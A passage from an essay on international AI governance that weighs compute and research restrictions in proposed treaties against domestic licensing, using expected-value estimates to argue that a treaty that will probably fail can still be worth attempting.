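After eight years, the project would fit under the proposed limit of 16 unmonitored chips, even if chips got no faster. A treaty that controlled only chips would steadily become less effective, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance, but leaves open which research a treaty should ban. If AI systems learn to do most of this research, monitoring people will no longer be enough.

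Delaying a halt also makes it harder to enforce. Chips spread to more places, and governments have time to build secret facilities. If someone trains a dangerous model before the treaty starts, inspectors would also have to control who runs it, which is more intrusive than controlling training.

Preparation therefore tends to make domestic risk more elastic, while the spread of chips and better algorithms makes foreign risk less so. This explains why sensible people disagree about waiting. Winter and Bullock focus mainly on whether a government can write and enforce good rules for its own companies. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, advises against steps that only keep open the option of stopping, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

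The proposals' early measures overlap more than their rhetoric does. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their agreement that starts with transparency and confidence-building, and Winter and Bullock also want governments to gather and share information. A register of large chip clusters would keep the option of a halt open for longer without committing anyone to halting. Research into better methods for seeing what an AI system has learned would also help. Koonin expects it to make future oversight easier and wants public money for it because companies underinvest in research that benefits everyone.

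### Can calling a risk fixed make it fixed?

The main objection to treating foreign AI risk as inelastic is that doing so may discourage efforts that would reduce it. If American officials believe that China will never stop, they won't offer terms that China might accept. Companies can reason the same way. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has suggested he joined the race partly because superintelligence would arrive with or without him. A developer who joins for this reason adds to the competition that makes stopping seem impossible.

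Koonin would reply that limits are real whether or not people talk about them, and that pursuing an unworkable treaty uses up time and goodwill. Politicians who think a treaty has solved the problem may also neglect defences.

Both arguments have some force, and the example helps weigh them. Suppose negotiating a treaty delays licensing by one of the ten years, so that if the treaty fails, licensing removes 1.8 points instead of 2. Counting only the risk removed, negotiating first is worthwhile if the treaty's chance of holding is above about 12%. If half of the benefit of licensing leaks abroad, the threshold falls to about 4%, because the government has less to lose by delaying licensing.

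So a treaty that would probably fail can still be worth attempting, as long as the government has something to fall back on. The relevant figure is the chance of a treaty if the government makes a serious attempt. An official who drops the idea because nobody is negotiating and the chance looks like 2% has estimated the chance without an attempt. If a serious attempt would raise it to 15%, dropping the idea was the wrong choice. If it would raise the chance only to 3%, Koonin is right that the effort would be better used elsewhere, unless there is a lot of leakage.

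It also helps to separate what nobody can change from what governments are unwilling to change. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but foreign developers could stop training larger ones if their governments forced them to. The broken agreements Koonin cites are good evidence that governments often won't do this, which makes a halt less likely but not impossible. Koonin also accepts that nuclear agreements slowed the spread of weapons where the United States and its allies applied sustained pressure.

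Small steps toward a treaty can be worth taking even if they are unlikely to succeed. In the example with costs, a treaty that holds has a net benefit of $150 billion, so each percentage point added to its chance of holding is worth $1.5 billion. Sending diplomats to a dialogue with no enforcement power costs far less than that.
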